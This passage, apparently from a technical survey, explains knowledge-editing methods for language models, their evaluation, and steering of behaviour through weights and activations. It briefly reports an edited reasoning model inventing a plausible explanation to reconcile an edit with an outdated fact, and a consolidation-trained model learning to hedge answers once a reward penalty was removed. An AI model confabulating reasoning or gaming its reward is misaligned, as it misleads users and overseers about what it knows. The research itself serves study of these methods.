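| ROME on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% (78.1%) |
| ROME on GPT-J, 10,000 edits | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT on GPT-J, 10,000 edits | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
| AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

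After 10,000 edits, ROME scored about the same as a coin toss between the two answers. MEMIT did well when it inserted 10,000 facts at once, but much worse on Llama 3 when it inserted 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches.

AlphaEdit scores highly on edit success and generalisation, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same scores. But locality still fell by more than 20 points, even though AlphaEdit's main purpose is to protect existing knowledge. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and CounterFact is designed to test subjects that resemble the edited one. These scores are now of historical interest, since later and more realistic tests have produced much less favourable results.

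### Editors that learn from example edits

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates from formulas. MEND instead trains a second, smaller system to produce them.

MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary training would use. For a single token, the gradient for $W$ is also one column multiplied by one row. The row is the key, and the column is an error signal for how the module's output should change. (When $C$ is the identity, ROME's update is exactly a gradient step on the squared error between $Wk_*$ and $v_*$, with the step size chosen to remove the error in a single step.) A plain gradient step can fit the new answer but damage others, so MEND's networks turn the column and row into a better update.

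MEND's networks learn from many example edits. Training favours updates that produce the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and that leave unrelated answers unchanged. MEND therefore needs no theory of where the model stores its facts, but it does need training examples that resemble the edits people will request later.

In the ROME experiments, a version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 97.0% on rewordings but only 5.5% on locality, so it also gave the new answer for almost every similar subject. ROME's designers ran this comparison against their own method. MEND's results also depend heavily on what it was trained to protect. It quickly got worse when making several edits at once. It processed 10,000 facts in 98 seconds but had almost no effect on GPT-J's answers.

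### Leaving the original weights alone

A third family of methods adds something to the model and keeps its original weights fixed.

SERAC keeps a list of edits outside the model. A classifier checks whether a stored edit applies to each new question. If one does, a smaller second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

GRACE works inside one layer, where it stores keys with replacement values and gives each key a radius. When a hidden state falls within a key's radius, GRACE substitutes that key's replacement value. If the radius is small, the edit doesn't apply to rewordings of the prompt, but if it is large, the edit also applies to questions about other subjects.

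WISE copies one of the model's feed-forward matrices and edits the copy. A routing rule sends each question through either the original or the copy. To reduce conflicts between edits, WISE puts each group of edits into a different part of the copy, then merges the groups.

Edits made with SERAC, GRACE and WISE are easier to reverse than a change to $W$, since removing the added component restores the original model. But each method needs an explicit rule for which questions an edit should affect, whereas in ROME this depends on the overlap between keys. If the rule is wrong about a question, the model can miss a relevant edit or apply an unrelated one.

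### Data, computation and access

| Method | Preparation | Making an edit | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Sample 100,000 keys from ordinary text | About 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL | Read and change its weights |
| MEMIT | Sample keys for every layer it edits | 7.4 hours for 10,000 facts on GPT-J | Read and change its weights |
| AlphaEdit | As for MEMIT, plus a projection matrix for each layer | Little more than MEMIT | Read and change its weights |
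| MEND | Collect example edits and train for hours or days | About 0.1 seconds on GPT-2 XL | Compute gradients and change its weights |
| SERAC | Train a classifier and a second model | Add the edit to a list | Route questions around the original model |
| GRACE, WISE | Choose a layer and set up a lookup or routing rule | Train a stored value or a copied matrix | Read and replace values inside a layer |

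The times come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide. MEMIT's 7.4 hours is under 3 seconds per fact, and most of the work could run in parallel. Numerical precision also affects the time. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J but 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model at lower precision.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that editing weights adds no work when the model later answers questions. If a component is added instead, it usually has to check every question, including the great majority unrelated to any edit.

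For a non-expert, access is probably a bigger obstacle than mathematics. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't run ROME on it. The developer can, and anyone with suitable hardware can run ROME on a copy of an open model. MEMIT's experiments on GPT-J fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and those on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX needed two.

Once an engineer has set everything up, a lay person could fill in a form with a subject, a prompt and a new answer. Other kinds of correction fit this form less well. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements about actions, which have no subject like the Space Needle. In such cases, someone has to decide which token to take the key from before the formula can run. *CounterMoral* used the last token of the phrase that describes the action.

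### Does editing depend on knowing where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they understood both where and how GPT-2 XL stores facts. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best at about the layers they had identified by causal tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many, the strongest effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods normally change. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, including the usual layer 6, and compared the results with the traces.

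Edits did not work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects, which suggests that a fact is not necessarily easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

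ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every tested layer except the last, so the choice of layer is less delicate than the 94.7% may suggest. Most of the variation probably came from the failure of that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain among the others. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a different set of facts or another way of locating them, so a ceiling on the scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

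They also tried tasks that seemed more likely to depend on location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The connection was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost the situation that causal tracing creates. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

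Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others, and that many layers could store a given fact while only some do. This is partly compatible with the original theory of Meng and colleagues, who conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is very weak evidence that the old fact was stored there.

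Causal tracing was still useful because it drew attention to feed-forward modules and to the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it takes its key from that token. It therefore relies on some understanding of how language models recall facts, but not on knowing where a particular fact is stored. People can edit a model without doing the tracing. *CounterMoral*, for example, uses the default layer in EasyEdit, a software toolkit for model editing.

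Hase and colleagues studied only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion weights, which limits the evidence. They think research into models' inner workings will probably improve editing eventually. For now, an engineer who edits a language model can predict much less about the result than a doctor who redraws the age curve in an additive model. The engineer can calculate how the edit will affect any given key in one matrix, but has to test the model to find out how its answers change.

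## What edited language models do afterwards

Researchers judge an edit by questioning the model before and after the edit. In early tests, ROME, MEMIT and later methods had success rates close to 100%. Since 2025, several groups have repeated such tests in conditions closer to ordinary use, and the same methods have done much worse.

### Scoring one fact

Besides edit success, generalisation and locality, some researchers test portability, which is whether the model's answers about facts that follow from the edit change too. For an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the tests might look like this:

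| Property | Prompt | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success, or reliability | The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris |
| Generalisation | Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Portability | Which country is the Space Needle in? | France |
| Locality | Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle, as before |

Each score is an average over many edits, and none is very informative on its own. If an edit's target answer is "Paris", a model that answers "Paris" to every question scores perfectly on edit success and generalisation. Locality is perfect for any method that changes nothing.

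Researchers also have to decide what counts as giving an answer. CounterFact only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. ZsRE, an older collection of factual questions, checks whether each token of the right answer, in turn, is the model's top prediction. Some newer tests let the model write freely and search its text for the answer.

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) applied all three tests to the same edited models. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and with two methods that put the new facts into the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of the four when the test compared two answers (86.6%), third when the model wrote freely (46.2%) and last when the test scored the answer token by token (31.2%). Comparing two answers makes weak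 edits look better than they are, because the new answer ("Paris") can become more likely than the original ("Seattle") while a third answer remains more likely than both.

### Tests that supplied part of the answer

Token-by-token tests normally use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer even if it would have written different ones. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", where each word is one token, and the model would have begun with "Stanford". It gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "Massachusetts", and almost any language model can continue from there. The model therefore scores three out of four, even though it would have given a different answer on its own.

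Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much credit a model can get this way. They asked an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights 2,000 questions from the ZsRE dataset. On about two-thirds of them, the model's answer differed from the dataset's. Under teacher forcing, the model still scored 37.6% on those questions, compared with 40.6% on the ones where the answers matched.

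Older tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides what the model would have written next. After an edit about when April Fools' Day ends, one model correctly began "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids one by one. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. The table shows edit success for Llama 3 8B on a sample of 3,000 questions. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a restricted form of ordinary fine-tuning.

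| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another language model marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

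For ROME, letting the model keep generating text did more harm than the other three changes combined. For GRACE, a few words of instruction undid most edits, probably by moving the hidden state outside the stored key's radius.

Across three models and six editing methods, average edit success on QAEdit was 95.6% in the older test and 38.9% in the realistic one. QAEdit's questions explain little of this gap, because scores on ZsRE and CounterFact also fell in the realistic test, to 43.8% and 55.7%.

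FT-M, ROME and MEMIT did better than the average, correcting more than half of the errors in the table's last row. Single edits also left unrelated answers largely intact. Some failures began with the right answer. One edited model correctly named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. A person could use the start of that reply, but the repetition would make the model a poor chatbot.

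The realistic test also relies on a language model to mark answers, and accuracy varies between models. Pohl and colleagues compared two of them with human ratings of 200 answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights agreed with people on about 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the dataset, but a Mistral model with 7 billion weights agreed on only 63% to 76%. Searching the text for the expected answer did nearly as well as the larger model, though it made some odd mistakes. For example, it marked an answer about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked as correct because the text later gave "Rome" as his birthplace.

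### Reading a locality score

A model can have a low locality score before any edit, so a low score afterwards is little evidence that the edit damaged other knowledge unless the same model scored higher beforehand. Liu and colleagues found that even on the ZsRE questions where Llama 3 agreed with the dataset, it reproduced the dataset's exact wording only 0.5% of the time. For example, it might write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

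CounterFact's version has the opposite weakness, because it compares only two answers. If the edit made the model say that Pike Place Market is in Portland, the test would record no damage as long as the model still rated "Seattle" as more likely than "Paris".

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-word probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer. This comparison detects small changes and works even on questions the model gets wrong. It measures change rather than harm, so someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

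### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Many of the same researchers had earlier asked whether edited models learn a fact or only a habit of producing certain words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The researchers then asked the model to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also edited the model with "is not English" and tested both prompts again.

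The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the edited answer ("English" in this example) after MEMIT edits. That answer is wrong in the second and fourth rows.

| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| is English | is not | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| is not English | is not | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
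| is not English | is | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

These methods take the key from the subject's name, which helps explain the result. The model reads from left to right, so words after "Darrieux" can't affect that key, and the edited layers return the same new value whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only later processing can take account of the "not". Editing with "is not English" has a similar problem, because the program only looks for a value that makes "English" the next word.

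Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. Their figures don't support this for Wiki-Counterfact, where the methods produced the edited answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases on Llama 3. How often the methods fail therefore depends on the dataset, and the experiment doesn't show why. The main results also lack a figure for unedited models. If an unedited Llama 3 often completes "is not" with "French", some of the failure comes from how the model handles negation in general, and editing only changes which wrong word appears.

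In a second test, edited models classified statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. With MEMIT on a Qwen model, 93.4% of CounterFact edits produced the new answer when the model was prompted directly, but the model classified only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. This suggests that many edits don't carry over to a different kind of question about the same fact. The measure is rough, though, because "true" was the expected answer for every statement, so a model that always output "true" would get a perfect score.

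### Consequences that don't follow

A person who learns that a country has a new prime minister can work out that the prime minister's spouse is someone new. MQuAKE tests whether edited language models can make inferences like this, using questions that chain two to four facts. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

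Pohl and colleagues let GPT-J write freely when answering MQuAKE questions about the consequences of edited facts. It answered 5.0% of them as the edits required before any edit, and 15.3% after MEMIT had changed its weights. When a program instead found the most relevant new facts and put them into the prompt, the figure rose to 21.3%, so the model still missed most of the consequences even with the facts in its prompt.

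On RippleEdits, which tests several kinds of inference, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than after editing with any of the four methods. With MEMIT, it scored 47.5%. This is possible because some of the questions test whether the model has kept its earlier knowledge, and an unedited model passes those by definition. The gains from new inferences were smaller than the losses elsewhere.

Ren and colleagues found a new difficulty when they edited a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. An edit could make the model produce the right next word, but its reasoning then often led back to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation to connect the two.

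### What should follow from an edit

Portability tests need agreement on what should follow from an edit. But Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that one stated fact often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change.

If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, a model that then denies the tower is in France is plainly wrong, but the correct account of the tower's history is unclear. If someone moved it, Seattle still built it for the 1962 World's Fair. If it was always in Paris, the history of the fair must change too. The editing form contains only a subject, a prompt and a new answer, so it doesn't specify which history is meant.

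Probability theory offers a partial solution. Suppose a model considered it nine times as likely that someone would move the tower as that the history books were wrong. If both possibilities predict the new fact equally well, learning it should not change that ratio, and the model should mostly keep believing the old history. The right update therefore depends on what the model believed before. If those beliefs were also faulty, a rational update could spread the fault to new answers.

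The objection applies most strongly to invented facts, which make up CounterFact and much of MQuAKE. Real corrections usually have consequences that someone can look up, such as who the new prime minister's spouse is. Even granting the objection, a model that puts the tower in Paris but not in France is wrong. But the objection does mean that a person who supplies one corrected fact may have given too little information to settle the rest, as when the official in the funding example left the steepness of the curve to the practitioner.

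### Many edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a model in use would need repeated edits. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another, three models edited with FT-M still gave the right answer for 40.5% of them on average. The other methods averaged about 3%. Yang and colleagues report 9.3% for those methods, but their table shows that this figure includes FT-M.

ROME and MEMIT got 0.2% or less of the corrections right. The models they edited also answered almost no unrelated questions correctly, so the edits had broken the models. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but got only about 2% of the corrections right.

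New edits also displace old ones. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Performance on the first batch started high and then fell sharply.

Making one edit at a time is a harsh test of MEMIT, which did best in Yang and colleagues' experiment when it made all 1,000 edits at once. Even then, its success rate stayed below 30%. MEMIT's advantage was clearer in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, which made up to 2,048 edits in one batch to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and then tested the models on general language tasks. MEMIT had smaller side effects than LoRA or either method of putting facts into the prompt. However, both models are old and small, and most of the tasks showed little difference between the methods.

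AlphaEdit works better than ROME on long sequences of edits, but its results vary widely. Ren and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B with 1, 10 and 100 facts, then with all of ZsRE, and let the model write freely each time. After the full set, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% for edit success, 55.5% for generalisation and only 8.6% for portability. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 ZsRE edits one at a time and found 18.7% edit success for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. On a Qwen model edited with CounterFact or QAEdit, AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure. Ren and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and to the model, which may account for much of the difference.

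Editing can damage more than a model's knowledge of facts. Ren and colleagues tested the edited DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. After ten edits with ROME, its average accuracy had fallen by 2.7 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. With AlphaEdit, accuracy barely changed even after 100 edits.

### A theory of why small edits do large damage

Ren and colleagues explain the damage through the geometry of hidden states, which can vary in thousands of directions. In practice they vary a great deal in some and hardly at all in others. If $c_k$ is how far an edit shifts the hidden state in direction $k$, and $s_k$ is the typical size of the hidden state in that direction before the edit, the relative change is

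$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

An edit that looks tiny overall can still be large compared with $s_k$, the usual size, in directions where $s_k$ is small. Suppose $s_k$ is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit that shifts both by 0.1 changes the first by 1% of its usual size and the second by ten times its usual size. If 100 such edits all push the same way, the second shift is 1,000 times the usual size.

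Measurements confirm the imbalance. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction is more than 100 million times as large as the weakest. As edits accumulated with MEMIT and ROME, larger relative changes went with lower edit success (correlations of −0.96 and −0.86, where −1 is a perfectly opposite order). For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The theory doesn't establish whether the weak directions matter. It doesn't assume that they carry meaning, and a large relative change in a direction that later layers ignore would do no harm. The correlations don't show whether they do matter, because distortion and damage would probably both grow with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. The calculation also assumes that the directions stay fixed, but Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones drift quickly as edits accumulate. They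 describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and say that better methods might still make weight edits work under carefully limited conditions.

### Training the model to use its edits

*EtCon* addresses the poor results in free generation most directly. Li and colleagues argue that an edit can store a fact without making the model use it, because the model is given the correct preceding words during editing but later has to continue from words it generated itself. They therefore add a second stage, called consolidation.

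In the first stage, the unedited model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new fact. They then train only a few feed-forward layers on this text. Raising a word's probability past a limit brings no further benefit in training, which keeps the changes small. In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each edited question. Reinforcement learning makes the better answers more likely, using a reward that depends mostly on whether the final answer is right.

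The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits, with another language model marking complete answers.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| No edit, then consolidation | 5.2% | 4.7% | 38.4% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| FT-M, then consolidation | 62.9% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
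| AlphaEdit, then consolidation | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| EtCon (both stages) | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

Neither the edits nor consolidation achieved much alone. In a separate test on CounterFact, EtCon's first stage alone had a success rate of 3.3%, compared with 67.1% after both stages. This supports the claim that a model can hold a new fact without reliably using it. The test conditions may have helped EtCon somewhat, because models were asked for step-by-step answers, which EtCon trains them to give, while methods such as AlphaEdit train only on the short answer.

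Success fell to 58.2% after 3,000 edits. On MQuAKE, a Qwen model edited with EtCon answered 54.1% of direct questions about the edited facts but only 24.2% of questions that needed two facts. Scores on general tests such as reading comprehension stayed close to the original model's, but locality fell in every experiment. Consolidation also didn't help a model that had already collapsed. After AlphaEdit had reduced the Qwen model's QAEdit score to zero, consolidation did not raise it.

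It also takes much more computation than a formula. The first stage takes about 6 seconds per edit, similar to MEMIT. The second needs reinforcement learning, the kind of training that editing was originally meant to avoid. It runs on eight high-end graphics cards and takes about an hour for every 15 training steps. Rewards were nearly stable after 15 steps, but the full setup lists 100, which would take nearly seven hours at the same speed.

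Li and colleagues also had to write a reward, with the usual risks. When they removed the penalty for extra text, the model learned to hedge. For example, after an edit changed Fernando Santos's citizenship to American, the model gave it as "United States of America, Portugal". Generalisation on CounterFact fell from 53.4% to 22.4%. When they removed the reward for consistent reasoning, the model sometimes gave the new answer and then immediately corrected itself.

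### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval avoids changing the weights at all. A program stores each new fact as text, finds the facts relevant to a question and puts them into the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with a simple retrieval method called SCR, and it did better than all of them in their main tests. These are the scores for the DeepSeek model on ZsRE:

| Method | Edits | Edit success | Generalisation | Portability | Locality |
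|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 3% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | Single | 36% | 42% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| ROME | In sequence | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | Single | 43% | 24% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit | In sequence | 46% | 35% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| SCR | Single | 85% | 84% | 41.9% | 15.5% |
| SCR | In sequence | 90% | 90% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

Locality scores are meaningful only in comparison with the unedited model's score, which was 15.5%. SCR matched that score exactly, while AlphaEdit lost about half of it over a sequence of edits. Even a single ROME edit removed most of it in this reasoning model.

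Retrieval slows the model down because every question needs a search and a longer prompt. Irrelevant facts can also make its answers worse. In Pohl and colleagues' tests, a retriever that always added the four closest facts lowered scores on general language tasks. The harm mostly shrank as the store grew, probably because the closest facts were then more relevant. Putting every new fact into the prompt worked for small batches but failed once the text no longer fitted.

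The results of ordinary fine-tuning depend heavily on the method. FT-M did best in Yang and colleagues' sequence of 1,000 edits. Another restricted form, FT-L, had almost no success even with single edits in Ren and colleagues' test of the DeepSeek model. Pohl and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat MEMIT on some datasets but badly damaged the models' general ability to predict text. They had tuned LoRA for batches of 16 edits, so other settings might have done less harm.

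All these experiments make few edits compared with the number of facts that change in the real world. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for comparing editing with retrieval and continued fine-tuning at a more practical scale. Its first version has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, so a method that breaks down after 1,000 edits would get through about 0.2% of the pairs.

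### Correcting false claims about people

When a chatbot says something false about a person, whether the company can fix the error matters more to that person than how. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave wrong answers when asked for a public figure's date of birth. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it from answers to prompts containing the person's name would also block everything else about that person.

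In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web when asked about people, and it had stopped repeating the claim. noyb argued that this wasn't enough, because the false information might remain inside the model. The man knew which statement was wrong and what the truth was, which is all the information a ROME edit requires, but he had no access to the weights and no way to check what they still contained.

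## Changing a model's behaviour through its weights

The Norwegian complaint concerned one false statement, but many complaints about chatbots concern conduct, such as flattering people or making things up. A form with a subject, a prompt and a new answer doesn't suit these complaints, because no single new answer would correct a habit of flattery. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that make a whole kind of behaviour more or less likely.

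### Rewriting a classifier's rule

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method for image classifiers. The researchers wanted a classifier to treat a snowy road like any other road. They took one picture of a police van, marked the road and pasted a snow texture over it. They then changed one layer of the classifier so that the snowy patch produced the same output as the bare road in the original picture. The update is rank-one, like that of ROME, which David Bau, one of the researchers, later helped develop.

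The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the edited classifier made only three more errors than the original.

A second test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP classify household objects as iPods. A single edit that made the model treat the word as a blank patch removed all of these errors. Fine-tuning also removed many of them but sometimes taught the model to associate the word with the object in the training picture.

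Fine-tuning used one altered picture and its label, while the edit used the same kind of picture with the original and the marked region, which together show what the model should ignore. Anyone who can use a photo editor could supply the original and the marked region, though the researchers needed a large set of artificial test cases to choose the layer.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Nobody can mark the region of a text that makes it rude. Task vectors instead define a behaviour by what training on examples of it does to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on such examples and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

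$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this gives the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves every weight the opposite way, which should make the behaviour rarer.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the researchers fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. They used a classifier to check 1,000 texts from each version for toxicity.

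| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |

Subtracting the vector worked better than fine-tuning on good examples, and it barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, measured by perplexity. The last row shows why perplexity matters, since a model that writes gibberish can also score low on toxicity. Perplexity was the only test of general ability, and it doesn't measure whether a model can still reason or answer questions.

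Vectors can also be combined. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two image-classification tasks to one model, it kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2%. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to give language models personality traits.

The toxicity result did not hold up well in a larger model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) found that plain task vectors couldn't make Llama 2 7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning or general knowledge. They attribute this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. Removing this component before subtracting the vector solved the problem in their tests.

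For example, suppose a model has two weights, one controlling rudeness and the other controlling fluency in short, informal comments, and both start at 1. Fine-tuning on rude comments changes them to 1.6 and 1.4, so the task vector is (0.6, 0.4). Subtracting it from the original weights gives (0.4, 0.6), which makes the model less rude but also less fluent in short, informal comments.

Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced in 2025, deals with this by fine-tuning a second copy on examples of the opposite behaviour. It uses the difference between the two copies:

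$$\tau = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

If training on polite comments moves the invented weights to (0.7, 1.4), the difference between the two copies is (0.9, 0). Both copies learned to write comments, so that change cancels. Subtracting half of the difference from the original model gives (0.55, 1), which changes only the rudeness. In a real model the cancellation is less exact because the two sets of examples usually differ in other ways too.

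### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. While the model is processing text, a program adds a vector $v$ to its hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{+}$ is the average hidden state when the model shows the behaviour and $\bar{h}_{-}$ is the average when it doesn't. The strength $\alpha$ can be negative. A vector can be computed from just one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", though *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes averages over many examples as more robust.

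Adding a steering vector and changing the weights differ mostly in deployment. The model returns to normal as soon as the program stops adding the vector, so a company could use a different strength for every user, whereas a weight change is built into the model and affects everyone who uses that copy. But a developer could also make the steering permanent, because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a fixed set of constants to the layer.

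Persona vectors, a 2025 method from Anthropic, apply this to character traits. The person only has to describe a trait in words, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model then answers prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and a second language model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states for the two sets of answers.

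Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared these methods on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They also tested their own method, which turns a steering vector into a lasting weight change without any fine-tuning:

$$\hat{W} = W + \alpha\,\bar{s}\,r^T$$

The column $\bar{s}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The row $r$ combines the main input directions of $W$, with signs chosen so that a typical input pushes the output along $\bar{s}$.

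The researchers instructed each model to show a trait and measured how much each method suppressed it. A language model scored the trait from 0 to 100. The figures in brackets are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model and trait | No change | Persona-vector steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Perin and colleagues' edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, evil | 95.4 (77.1%) | 58.7 (74.9%) | 8.6 (75.9%) | 1.6 (77.2%) | 0.5 (76.7%) |
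| Llama 3.1, hallucinating | 97.5 (77.1%) | 79.1 (77.3%) | 26.0 (75.6%) | 3.3 (0.3%) | 1.9 (78.5%) |
| Llama 3.1, sycophantic | 92.1 (77.1%) | 53.7 (76.3%) | 32.3 (76.7%) | 24.9 (77.6%) | 14.6 (77.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5, evil | 69.9 (78.5%) | 12.8 (78.3%) | 24.5 (79.7%) | 0.0 (15.7%) | 0.2 (77.6%) |
| Qwen 2.5, hallucinating | 79.9 (78.5%) | 38.6 (74.3%) | 33.7 (76.7%) | 0.0 (74.6%) | 0.1 (72.6%) |
| Qwen 2.5, sycophantic | 64.7 (78.5%) | 10.9 (75.6%) | 10.5 (79.8%) | 5.8 (80.4%) | 3.1 (78.7%) |

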